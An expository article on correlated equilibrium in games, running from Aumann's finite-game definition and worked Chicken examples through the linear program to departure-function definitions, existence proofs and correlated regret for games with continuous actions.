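# Correlated equilibrium in games with continuous actions: definition, regret and the difficulty of computing it

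## Games, joint actions and recommended play

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' combined choices in a game, such that no player, on learning their own part, would rather do something else. It generalises the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, in which players choose independently. Robert Aumann introduced it in 1974. When every player has a finite list of actions, the definition reduces to finitely many linear inequalities, and an ordinary linear program can find a solution. But many games offer a continuum of actions, such as any price in a range for a firm or any level of output for a power station. In these games, there are infinitely many inequalities and infinitely many probabilities to constrain. The finite case deserves careful treatment because several parts of it fail when actions are continuous.

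A game in this sense has $n$ players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everybody does. The players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. Write $A_i$ for the action set of player $i$. A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is one action for each player, taken together, and $u_i(a)$ is what player $i$ then gets. It helps to split a joint action into $(a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. (Many authors write "pure strategy profile" for a joint action.)

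### Private chance and shared chance

Players can choose their actions at random. If they do so independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the players' separate probabilities. Each player's own distribution over actions is called a mixed strategy, and the resulting distribution over joint actions is called a product distribution. A Nash equilibrium is a mixed strategy for each player such that nobody can raise their own average payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If players instead base their choices on shared or related random signals, their actions are correlated. A joint-action distribution, meaning any assignment of probabilities to the joint actions that adds up to one, covers both cases.

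Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example of what players can gain from a shared random signal. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Suppose both players watch one fair coin, and only the first defects on heads and only the second on tails. Each then averages 3, which is more than they get from mutual cooperation. They cannot do this by randomizing independently, because all four joint actions would then sometimes occur. The scheme isn't stable, though, because a player who is meant to cooperate knows that the other is defecting and would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. Correlation therefore widens the range of what players could do together, but a further condition is needed to identify what they would go along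 with.

Correlated play allows a wider range of distributions over joint actions than independent play, but it takes more numbers to describe. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Coupled Optimization Framework for Correlated Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, point out that independent play needs one number for each action of each player, while correlated play needs one for each joint action. With three players and ten actions each, that is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 numbers for independent play and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 for correlated play.

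### The mediator

Now give the players some help. A mediator whom everyone trusts draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player, in private, that player's own action and nothing more. Nobody has to obey. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise their average payoff by doing something other than what they hear, so long as the others follow their recommendations. (A full plan of replacements, "when I hear this, I'll do that", is a departure function; games with continuous actions will need it.)

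The mediator is a later interpretation of the idea. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974), the players have private information about a common random event. Forges and Ray (2024), in a fiftieth-anniversary review that adds "Back to the roots" to Aumann's title, go over one of his examples. A random device lands on A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether it was A, the second only whether it was C, and each picks an action accordingly. They note that no mediator explicitly appears in the 1974 paper, and that the name "correlated equilibrium" comes from Rosenthal, writing in the same year.

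By 1987, Aumann was using a model in which chance "suggests" an action to each player, who learns nothing else. Players can still sustain every distribution over joint actions that they could sustain with richer private information. If the same action is best for a player given each of several pieces of information, it is also best on average over them, so a mediator can recommend the action without passing on the information.

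### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other. Each can swerve or drive on. Here are the payoffs, Row's first and Column's second, in the numbers that Aumann used:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other drives on and gets 7. There is also a third, in mixed strategies. If Column swerves with probability $q$, Row gets $6q + 2(1-q)$ from swerving and $7q$ from driving on. These are equal when $q = 2/3$. By symmetry, both drivers swerve with probability $2/3$, so they crash with probability $1/9$ and each gets $14/3$ on average, or about 4.67.

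Now the mediator has three cards, one for each joint action except the crash, and draws one with equal probability. If both drivers obey, each averages $(6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5$.

If Row hears "drive on", only one card is possible, and on that card Column swerves. Row gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving, so Row obeys. If Row hears "swerve", two cards are possible and equally likely, so given what Row knows, Column will swerve or drive on with probability one half each. Row's expected payoff is $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$ from obeying and $(7 + 0)/2 = 3.5$ from driving on, so Row obeys again. The game is symmetric, so Column obeys too.

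The scheme works because each driver sees only their own instruction. If the mediator showed both drivers the whole card, the scheme would fail, because on the card where both swerve, each could get 7 instead of 6 by driving on. A driver told only to swerve does so because the other might be about to drive on.

Forges and Ray review the laboratory evidence on whether people follow recommendations, including a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich. Subjects in that experiment followed about 75% of recommendations when these came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% when they didn't. With only two actions, 53% is not far from what chance would produce. The 75% is clearly better, but it still leaves a good deal of disobedience that the theory doesn't explain.

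Markets and roads have no obvious mediator, but the main point of Aumann's 1987 paper is that a correlated equilibrium can arise without one. Suppose the players start from the same probabilities about the state of the world (including what everyone will do), receive different private information, and each pick the best action given what they know. If all this is common knowledge among them, the distribution of their joint actions is a correlated equilibrium. The result depends on the shared starting probabilities. Aumann gave a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and showed that players with different starting probabilities can each expect to win 3.

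### The inequalities as a linear program

The check on Row generalises. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the mediator draws joint action $a$. A player who hears $a_i$ works out the conditional probability of each $a_{-i}$, which is $\mu(a_i, a_{-i})$ divided by the total probability of hearing $a_i$. Obeying is at least as good as switching to some other action $b_i$ if the average gain from obeying, under those conditional probabilities, is not negative. The divisor is the same positive number in every term, so one can multiply it away. What remains is

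$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

for every player $i$ and every ordered pair of different actions $a_i$, $b_i$. If the mediator never recommends $a_i$, the left side is zero and the condition holds trivially. Clearing the divisor looks like bookkeeping, but it leaves an expression that is linear in the unknown probabilities $\mu(a)$. And there is no need to check whole plans of replacement separately, because the gain from such a plan is the sum of the gains from its single switches, as Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games*, set out.

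For Chicken there are four such conditions. Let $s$ be the probability that both swerve, $r$ that Row alone drives on, $c$ that Column alone drives on, and $x$ that they crash. When Row hears "swerve", the condition is $6s + 2c \ge 7s$, or $2c \ge s$. When Row hears "drive on", it is $7r \ge 6r + 2x$, or $r \ge 2x$. Column's two conditions are $2r \ge s$ and $c \ge 2x$. Any non-negative $s$, $r$, $c$ and $x$ that add up to one and satisfy all four conditions form a correlated equilibrium.

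These conditions can be used to find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The total is $12s + 9(r + c)$, so the mediator wants $s$ as large as possible. Adding $2c \ge s$ to $2r \ge s$ gives $r + c \ge s$, so $s$ can't exceed one half. At the optimum, both drivers swerve half the time and each drives on alone a quarter of the time. This gives each an expected payoff of 5.25, slightly better than the three equal cards, and leaves a driver who hears "swerve" indifferent between swerving and driving on. The answer depends on the payoffs. In the lecture slides *Correlated Equilibria*, von Stengel works through a Chicken-type game with payoffs of 4 each for mutual caution, 5 and 1 when one player goes alone, and 0 each for the crash. There the conditions require that neither $s$ nor $x$ exceed $r$ or $c$, and the three equal cards give the highest total payoff.

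Maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) shows that the objective can be the total payoff or, with one extra variable, the payoff of the worst-off player. The program has one variable for each joint action and one constraint for each player and ordered pair of that player's different actions. The joint-action variables must also be non-negative and add up to one.

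With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, that makes $m^n$ variables and $nm(m-1)$ constraints. Two players with ten actions give 100 variables and $2 \times 10 \times 9 = 180$ constraints. Three players give 1,000 variables and 270 constraints. (Jiang and Leyton-Brown also write a row comparing each action with itself, which reduces to $0 \ge 0$, so their formula gives 200 and 300.)

Adding players increases the number of variables much faster than the number of constraints. Ten players with ten actions each would need ten billion variables and only 900 constraints. The program is still modest in size relative to its input, because the payoff table also has an entry for every joint action. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, call such problems easy "but for the wrong reason", and they and others have found ways to avoid writing out the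 full table for many games with a compact description. Adding actions increases both counts, even with only two players. If each of two firms can name any price between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, the program has about a million variables and two million constraints.

### Nash equilibria and mixtures of them

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator draws each player's action independently, using the mixed strategies of a Nash equilibrium, a player learns nothing from a recommendation about what the others were told. The left side of the inequality is then the probability of recommending $a_i$ times the difference between the average payoffs of $a_i$ and $b_i$ against the others' mixed strategies. The product is zero if $a_i$ is never recommended. Otherwise $a_i$ must be a best reply, since the player could gain by shifting weight away from any action that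 isn't, and so the difference can't be negative. Li and colleagues prove the converse, that a correlated equilibrium that is also a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken has $s = 4/9$, $r = c = 2/9$ and $x = 1/9$, and it meets all four conditions with equality.

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, since Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and any such equilibrium is also a correlated one. Von Stengel presents a direct proof by linear programming duality. In this proof, an adversary chooses, for each player, the rates of switching from each action to each other action. For any such rates, there are probabilities for that player's actions at which the flow out of every action equals the flow into it. Switching then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the adversary gains nothing. By duality, there is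 a single distribution under which the adversary gains nothing whatever rates it chooses, and that distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

The set of correlated equilibria is convex: any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is another. This is because the conditions that define the set are linear inequalities, and if two distributions satisfy a linear inequality, so does any weighted average of them. The mediator can produce such an average by choosing at random which of the two distributions to draw from, without announcing the choice. Players who would obey every recommendation under either distribution will also obey without knowing which one is in use.

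An average of Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, averaging the two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on gives a traffic light, where a fair coin decides who goes. The drivers cannot reproduce this by randomizing independently. With the payoffs that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use, which are the same as von Stengel's, the light gives each driver an expected payoff of 3, against 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. With Aumann's payoffs it gives 4.5, slightly less than the mixed equilibrium's $14/3$.

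The correlated equilibria include all the Nash equilibria and all mixtures of them. In Chicken, they also include others with a higher total payoff. The two drivers' payoffs add up to 9 in the pure Nash equilibria and $28/3$ in the mixed one, so no mixture of Nash equilibria can give a total above $28/3$. The three cards give 10. Aumann notes, however, that in two-player zero-sum games the correlated equilibria are only mixtures of pairs of optimal strategies, so a mediator cannot improve either player's expected payoff.

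### Measures, point masses and support

In a finite game, one can describe a distribution over joint actions by listing the probability of each one. A continuum of actions requires a more general description, called a probability measure. It gives every set of joint actions, apart from some pathological ones, a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the drawn joint action falls in that set. The set of all joint actions has probability 1, and the probabilities of sets that don't overlap add up.

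The simplest measure is a point mass, which puts all the probability on a single joint action. A mediator who always recommends the same joint action uses a point mass, and a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes is a correlated equilibrium of this kind. Any distribution over finitely many joint actions is a weighted sum of point masses. Its support is the set of joint actions with positive probability, which has three members in the three-card example and all four in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken.

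Some correlated equilibria have quite small support even when the game is large. Germano and Lugosi (2006), in *Existence of sparsely supported correlated equilibria*, proved a bound on the smallest support, which Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, state as one more than the number of incentive constraints. With three players and ten actions each, some correlated equilibrium therefore uses at most 271 of the 1,000 joint actions. The bound holds because a linear program that has a solution has one at a corner of the feasible set, where there are no more non-zero variables than constraints, counting the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. The bound doesn't help for two players with equally many actions, because it is never smaller than the number of joint actions. It also grows roughly with the square of the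 number of actions, so it gives no finite limit when the actions form a continuum.

A measure need not contain any point masses. Under the uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, for example, the probability of each interval in that range equals its length, so each single number has probability zero, although some number always comes up.

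## The definition for continuous action sets

In a finite game, a correlated equilibrium is a distribution over action profiles that satisfies one inequality for each player, recommended action and alternative action. Keeping these inequalities and replacing their sums with integrals does not give a useful definition for continuous action sets. If a distribution gives each individual action probability zero, as the uniform distribution does, it satisfies every inequality whatever the payoffs.

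### One recommendation at a time

Suppose player 1 chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and player 2 chooses a number $y$ between 0 and 1. Player 1's payoff is $x$, and player 2's payoff is always 0. The mediator draws the pair $(x, y)$ uniformly from the unit square. From here on, we write the inequalities with the gain from departing on the left, so an equilibrium requires a gain of at most zero.

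Suppose player 1 is told to play $x = 0.3$ and considers playing 1 instead. The inequality sums the gain, 0.7, over all joint actions in which player 1 is told exactly 0.3. These joint actions form a vertical line segment in the square. A line segment has no area, so its probability is zero and the inequality becomes $0 \le 0$. The same happens for every recommendation and alternative, and for player 2. Yet player 1 gets an average payoff of 1/2 by obeying and would get 1 by always playing action 1, a gain of 1/2.

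A player who hears 0.3 would still rather play 1, so the original idea of equilibrium still works. But the definition multiplies the inequality by the probability of the recommendation to remove the divisor. In a finite game this only rescales the inequality, while here it multiplies a gain of 0.7 by zero. Adding up the single switches doesn't recover the gain, because probabilities add up over a finite list or an infinite sequence of separate events, but not over a continuum of them. A continuum of switches that each gain zero can therefore gain 1/2 together.

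Stein, in *Computation and Characterization of Equilibria in Polynomial Games*, calls this version of the condition "an instructive failed attempt". Its inequalities constrain a player only at actions that the player is told to take with positive probability, even if every joint action has probability zero. For example, if the mediator always tells player 1 to play 0.5 and tells player 2 a uniformly random number, every joint action has probability zero, but player 1's inequalities at 0.5 still constrain the distribution. Player 2's inequalities hold trivially because each of player 2's actions has probability zero.

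Defining correlated equilibrium directly through conditional probabilities, without multiplying through, is delicate. A distribution determines a player's beliefs only for almost all recommendations, so it doesn't settle what the player should believe after one particular recommendation of probability zero. Stein and colleagues cite the technical difficulties of conditional distributions as their reason for not starting there.

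### Departure functions

The definition that works replaces single switches with whole plans. A departure function for player $i$ is a function $\varphi_i$ from $A_i$ to $A_i$ that gives the action to play in place of each recommended one. Obeying corresponds to $\varphi_i(a_i) = a_i$, and always playing 1 corresponds to a constant function. A joint-action distribution $\mu$ is a correlated equilibrium if

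$$\int \bigl[u_i(\varphi_i(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\, d\mu(a) \;\le\; 0$$

for every player $i$ and every measurable departure function $\varphi_i$. The integral is the player's average gain from following the plan while the others obey. Hart and Schmeidler (1989), in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, used this definition for infinite games, and it has become the standard one. In the example above, the constant function 1 gives $\int_0^1 (1 - x)\,dx = 1/2$, so the uniform distribution fails. The correlated equilibria of that game are exactly the distributions under which player 1 plays 1 with probability one.

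In a finite game, this definition is equivalent to the list of inequalities but includes many redundant conditions. For a player with ten actions, it has one condition for each of ten billion departure functions, while the list has one for each of 90 single switches.

A distribution can satisfy the new condition even though every single action has probability zero. Suppose both players get $-(x-y)^2$, so each wants to match the other, and the mediator draws one number uniformly from $[0,1]$ and recommends it to both. A player who obeys gets 0, and a player who follows $\varphi$ instead averages $-\int_0^1 (\varphi(t) - t)^2\,dt$, which is never positive, so this is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator instead draws the two numbers independently, each player averages $-1/6$ by obeying and $-1/12$ by always playing 1/2. Deviating gains 1/12, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. Each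 player's recommendation is uniform on $[0,1]$ in both cases, so the inequalities for single recommendations hold trivially for both distributions.

The word "measurable" rules out departure functions for which the integral has no value. Suppose a player plans to switch actions when the recommendation is in some set $B$ and to obey otherwise. The average payoff then depends on the probability that the recommendation is in $B$, and some pathological sets have no probability. A departure function is measurable if, for every interval of actions, the recommendations that it sends into the interval form a Borel set. The Borel sets are the intervals and everything one can build from them by countable unions, intersections and complements, and every probability measure gives them a value. Constant functions, continuous functions, thresholds and functions pieced together from finitely many of these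 are all measurable, and one has to construct a non-measurable function deliberately. In a finite game, every function is measurable.

### What can replace the departure functions

The definition is correct but awkward to use. The departure functions form an enormous collection, and each one sits inside the payoff function, as $u_i(\varphi_i(a_i), a_{-i})$, where even a simple payoff can turn into something complicated. Stein and colleagues prove that several smaller collections of conditions pick out the same equilibria. Their results apply to continuous games, meaning games in which every action set is compact and every payoff is a continuous function of the joint action. (A set of numbers or vectors is compact if it is closed and bounded.)

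To test whether a distribution is a correlated equilibrium, it is enough to check departure functions that take finitely many values. Stein and colleagues take this from a more general lemma in Stoltz and Lugosi (2005), *Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies*. Because the payoffs are continuous and the action sets compact, one can divide a player's actions into finitely many pieces such that moving within a piece changes that player's payoff by less than $\delta$, whatever the others do. Replacing each value of a departure function with a fixed action from the same piece gives a function that takes finitely many values, and its average gain differs from the original's by less than $\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as one likes, if no finite-valued function has a positive average gain, no departure function does.

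Stoltz and Lugosi also studied when continuous departure functions suffice, which depends on the shape of the action set. If a player can choose any number in $[0,1]$ or in $[2,3]$, a continuous function can't send half of $[0,1]$ into $[2,3]$ and leave the other half where it is, although the player could depart this way. Convex action sets don't have such gaps.

A further step removes departure functions altogether. Pick a set $B$ of recommendations and one fixed action $b_i$, and require that the player not gain by playing $b_i$ whenever the recommendation falls in $B$:

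$$\int_{B \times A_{-i}} \bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\, d\mu(a) \;\le\; 0$$

for every player $i$, every measurable set $B$ and every action $b_i$. This is the finite inequality with a set of recommendations in place of a single one. Stein (2007), in *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria in Infinite Games*, gives a short proof that it is equivalent to the definition. "Play $b_i$ on hearing something in $B$, otherwise obey" is itself a departure function, so every correlated equilibrium satisfies the condition. In the other direction, a departure function with finitely many values splits the recommendations into finitely many sets, with one fixed replacement on each. The gains on these sets add up to the total gain, so if none of them is positive, neither is the total.

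The uniform example shows why $B$ has to vary. Player 1 gains nothing by always playing 1/2, since the average recommendation is already 1/2, but gains $\int_0^{1/2} (1/2 - x)\,dx = 1/8$ by playing 1/2 only when the recommendation is below 1/2.

Hart and Schmeidler considered this condition as a possible definition. They set it aside because it did not obviously express the idea of correlated equilibrium, and conjectured that it was not equivalent in general. Stein proved that it is equivalent when payoffs are continuous. According to Stein's slides, $B$ need only range over intervals when actions are numbers in an interval. Each condition for a player then depends on three numbers: the two ends of the interval and the replacement action.

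One can also replace the set with a weight. Choose a function $f$ that gives each recommendation a weight of zero or more, and require

$$\int f(a_i)\,\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\, d\mu(a) \;\le\; 0$$

for every player $i$, every action $b_i$ and every $f$ in some class. If $f$ is 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere, this is the condition on sets. Stein and colleagues show that the class can equally well be all bounded measurable functions, all continuous functions or, when actions are numbers or vectors, just the squares of polynomials. The reason is approximation. A continuous function can agree with any measurable weight except on a set of very small probability, and the square of a polynomial can come as close as one likes to any continuous weight. To find such a polynomial, approximate the square root of the weight and then square the result. In the uniform example, the weight $(1-x)^2$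 with replacement 1 gives $\int_0^1 (1-x)^3\,dx = 1/4$, so the distribution fails this test too.

The weights have a fairly natural game-theoretic meaning, although Stein and colleagues say they have no obvious one. If $f$ never exceeds 1, one can read $f(a_i)$ as the probability that the player switches to $b_i$ on hearing $a_i$, and the integral is then the average gain from this randomized plan. Scaling a bounded weight down to at most 1 doesn't affect whether the integral is positive. Weights are also practical because they multiply the payoff instead of appearing inside it. If the payoffs are polynomials and the weight is the square of a polynomial, the integrand is a polynomial, which some algorithms exploit.

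The results carry over, with one change, to distributions that are only nearly in equilibrium. In an ε-correlated equilibrium, no departure function gains a player more than ε on average. To test this, one has to consider several replacement actions at once, because two switches that each gain 0.6ε would pass separately but together gain 1.2ε. Each replacement action has its own weight, and the weights for any recommendation add up to at most 1.

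### Existence through Nash equilibria

Every continuous game has a correlated equilibrium. The quickest proof is that every such game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game with finitely many players, compact action sets and continuous payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof uses the map from each combination of mixed strategies to the set of best replies to it. A combination that belongs to its own set of best replies is a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a map of this kind, from points to convex sets, has such a point in finite-dimensional space. Glicksberg extended the theorem to the infinite-dimensional spaces that contain the mixed strategies over a continuum.

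As in finite games, every mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Stein's thesis verifies this using the integral definition. Because the players draw their actions independently, a player who follows a departure function earns an average of the payoffs from fixed actions against the others' mixed strategies, and none of those payoffs exceeds the equilibrium payoff.

Concave games have an even simpler correlated equilibrium, a point mass on a single joint action. In these games the action sets are convex and compact, and each player's payoff is continuous. The payoff is also concave in the player's own action, so playing the average of two actions pays at least the average of what the two pay. Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that these games have a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. That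 equilibrium is the point mass, and the integral reduces to a comparison of two payoffs.

Concavity gives this result because it makes each player's set of best replies convex, so Kakutani's theorem applies to the actions themselves. Without concavity, a player may have two best replies with only worse actions between them. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, both from $[0,1]$, and player 1 gets $(x-y)^2$ while player 2 gets $-(x-y)^2$. Player 2 wants to match player 1's action and player 1 wants to be as far as possible from player 2's, so no single joint action is an equilibrium. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In this game, player 2 plays $1/2$ and player 1 plays 0 or 1 with probability $1/2$ each.

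Rosen also proved that the equilibrium is unique in what he calls strictly concave games. Despite the name, these games must satisfy more than strict concavity, which the encyclopedia entry *Concave game* mentions as only one of several technical conditions. In the matching game with payoffs $-(x-y)^2$, each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action, yet every joint action with $x = y$ is a Nash equilibrium.

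These results require continuity. Stein gives an example with one player, who chooses a number in $[0,1]$ and receives that number, except that choosing 1 gives 0. Every distribution has an average payoff below 1, so the player can always gain by switching to some number closer to 1, and the game has no equilibrium of any kind. Sion and Wolfe published a two-player zero-sum example in 1957, in which, according to *All Games*, the discontinuities rule out even approximate equilibria in mixed strategies. Their game has no correlated equilibrium either, because a correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game would give each player an optimal strategy, and the two strategies together would be a Nash equilibrium.

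### Existence by a limit of finite games

A proof through Nash equilibria relies on a fixed-point theorem, which is a heavy tool for a set that linear inequalities define. Hart and Schmeidler avoided it. They proved existence for finite games by linear programming duality and then extended the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium. (Nau and McCardle (1990) gave another elementary proof, based on the idea that the players' joint behaviour should offer no opportunities for arbitrage.)

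The extension to continuous games starts by restricting each player to a finite grid of actions, spaced so closely that moving from any action to a nearby grid action changes that player's payoff by at most ε. The restricted game is finite, so it has a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another grid action. Any action off the grid is at most ε better than a nearby grid action, so this equilibrium is an ε-correlated equilibrium of the original game.

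Because the action sets are compact, the distributions have a limit as ε shrinks to zero, in the sense that the average of every continuous function approaches its average under the limit distribution. Stein notes that this finishes the proof for Nash equilibria. It doesn't for correlated equilibria, because a departure function may jump, and averages of functions that jump need not converge. Suppose the mediator recommends $1/2 + 1/n$, and the player plans to obey up to 1/2 and switch above it. The player switches for every $n$ but obeys in the limit, where the recommendation is exactly 1/2.

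Hart and Schmeidler dealt with this through a more careful limit argument. The weights make it easier to see why the limit is an equilibrium. Continuous weights are enough to characterise correlated equilibria, and with a continuous weight everything under the integral is continuous, so the inequalities still hold in the limit. Stein and colleagues present much of their theory as an expansion of Hart and Schmeidler's argument. They prove the result for finitely many players and credit Hart and Schmeidler with extending it to any number.

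### Games with private signals

Many economic models add private information. Each player first observes a signal, such as a firm's own costs, and then chooses an action. A strategy is a plan that assigns an action, or a distribution over actions, to every possible signal, and the mediator recommends plans. Stinchcombe (2011), in *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies*, studies such games with compact action sets and payoffs that are continuous in the actions. Robert Simon had shown that some of these games have no Nash equilibrium, so Glicksberg's theorem can't be used to show that a correlated equilibrium always exists. Cotter had published a proof in 1991 that one always does, but Stinchcombe found an error in its main step.

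His counterexample is a coordination game in which two players observe the same number, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and each chooses L or R. Each gets 10 if both choose L, 2 if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the interval is cut into $2^n$ equal stripes, and both players choose L on every other stripe and R on the rest. They always coordinate, each averages 6, and this is a Nash equilibrium for every $n$. As the stripes get finer, each player's plan approaches "play L or R with probability one half, whatever the number". Two players who do that independently coordinate only half the time and average 3. These limiting plans are not an equilibrium, because against such an opponent L yields an expected payoff of 5 and R only 1.

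Cotter had argued that a correlating device could always restore the coordination lost in such a limit. He first represented the device with finitely additive probabilities, which add up over finitely many separate events but not necessarily over an infinite sequence of them. He then replaced these with an ordinary probability distribution over plans that was supposed to be "nearby". In Stinchcombe's example, the only candidate puts probability one on the pair of coin-tossing plans. A distribution that always recommends the same pair of plans is a correlated equilibrium only if that pair is a Nash equilibrium, and this one isn't. The game does have correlated equilibria (both players could always play L), so the example refutes Cotter's proof but leaves open whether his theorem is true.

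Stinchcombe gave a different proof. He gives each player an extra signal, which records where the original signal falls in an infinitely fine division of the possible signals. He makes "infinitely fine" precise with nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinitely small numbers. In the striped example, the extra signal preserves the information about which stripe the players are on, which is lost in an ordinary limit. The extra signals would change the game if they told players anything new about each other's information, so the hard part is showing that they don't. Stinchcombe proves this, and also that the enlarged game has a Nash equilibrium and that any such equilibrium produces the same outcomes as a correlated equilibrium of the original game. So every game in the class has a correlated equilibrium. The class includes models in which firms choose how much to produce, knowing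 their own costs and some common market information such as input prices. Stinchcombe described the existence of a Nash equilibrium in these models as an open question.

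## Correlated regret and the test for equilibrium

The definition of a correlated equilibrium puts one condition on a distribution for each player and each departure function. All of a player's conditions fit into a single number, the most that the player can gain on average by departing from the recommendations. This number is the player's correlated regret. For player $i$ and a joint-action distribution $\mu$,

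$$R_i(\mu) \;=\; \sup_{\varphi_i} \int \bigl[u_i(\varphi_i(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\, d\mu(a),$$

where $\varphi_i$ ranges over the measurable departure functions. The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that none of the gains exceeds. It is the largest gain if there is one. In the one-player game where each number below 1 pays its own value and 1 pays nothing, a player who hears 1/2 can gain any amount below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself, so the regret is 1/2 although no departure function achieves it. In continuous games some departure function always does.

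In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma with the shared coin, a player who hears "cooperate" would gain 1 by defecting. Each player hears "cooperate" half the time and has nothing to gain by deviating otherwise, so each has a correlated regret of 1/2. Regret is measured in units of payoff, so a regret of 0.01 may be negligible in one game and large in another.

### Why the regret is never negative

Obeying is itself a departure function with zero gain, so the supremum of the gains, $R_i(\mu)$, is at least zero for every distribution $\mu$. A distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when $R_i(\mu) = 0$ for every player, or equivalently when $R_i(\mu) \le 0$ for every player. An ε-correlated equilibrium is a distribution with $R_i(\mu) \le \varepsilon$ for every player.

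A departure function can lower a player's average payoff. In Chicken with the three equal cards, a driver who always swerves averages $(6+6+2)/3 = 14/3$, 1/3 less than the 5 from obeying. A driver who always drives on also averages $(7+7+0)/3 = 14/3$. In a correlated equilibrium the largest gain from any departure function is zero, and most of the other gains are usually negative.

When players minimize costs instead of maximizing payoffs, the signs reverse. The regret is then the average cost of obeying minus the lowest average cost that departure functions can reach, and it is again never negative. In a correlated equilibrium, no departure function lowers a player's average cost.

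The sign of regret matters when adding up several players' regrets. If three players' regrets are non-negative and add up to 0.3, none of them exceeds 0.3. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $O(\log T)$ Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (2022) proves a fast learning guarantee using the "seemingly trivial observation" that swap regret, the correlated regret of a learner's own history of play, is never negative. The paper also warns that when players compare themselves only with fixed actions, a bound on the sum gives little information about the largest regret, because that kind of regret can be negative.

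### The best reply to each recommendation

What a player plans to do on hearing 0.3 puts no restriction on what the player plans to do on hearing 0.4. The best departure function therefore consists of the best reply to each recommendation, worked out separately. If the mediator uses only finitely many joint actions, the regret is

$$R_i(\mu) \;=\; \sum_{a_i} \,\max_{b_i} \,\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\bigr].$$

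The outer sum runs over the recommendations that player $i$ might hear, while $b_i$ ranges over all the player's actions, including those the mediator never recommends. Stein and colleagues prove an equivalent statement. A distribution of this kind is an ε-correlated equilibrium exactly when one can give each of a player's recommendations an allowance, with the allowances adding up to at most ε, so that replacing a recommendation with another action never gains more than that recommendation's allowance.

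With a continuum of recommendations, write $E$ for the average under $\mu$ and $E[\,\cdot \mid a_i]$ for the average given that player $i$ has heard $a_i$. Then

$$R_i(\mu) \;=\; E\Bigl[\max_{b_i} E\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i\bigr]\Bigr] - E\bigl[u_i(a)\bigr],$$

which is the average payoff from best replies minus the average payoff from obeying. The ambiguity about beliefs after a single recommendation of probability zero does no harm here, because two versions of the player's beliefs can differ only on a set of recommendations with total probability zero, and the outer average ignores such a set.

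The two formulas for $R_i$ agree in a continuous game. No departure function can beat the best reply to any recommendation, so the supremum is at most the best-reply value. The reverse inequality uses the same approximation as the proof that finite-valued departure functions are enough. There is a finite list of actions such that every action's payoff is within $\delta$ of the payoff of some action on the list. After each recommendation, the player chooses the best action on the list, or the earliest if several tie. This rule compares finitely many measurable quantities, so it is a measurable departure function. Its payoff falls short of the best-reply value by at most $\delta$, which can be arbitrarily small.

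The matching game, in which both players get $-(x-y)^2$, shows how convenient this form can be. Player 1's best reply to the recommendation $x$ is $m(x)$, the average of $y$ given $x$, so the regret is the average of $(x - m(x))^2$, the squared distance between the recommendation and the best reply. Suppose the mediator draws $t$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and recommends $t$ to player 1 and $3t/4$ to player 2. Each player can work out the other's recommendation, and each recommendation differs from the best reply by $t/4$. Both regrets are therefore the average of $t^2/16$, which is $1/48$.

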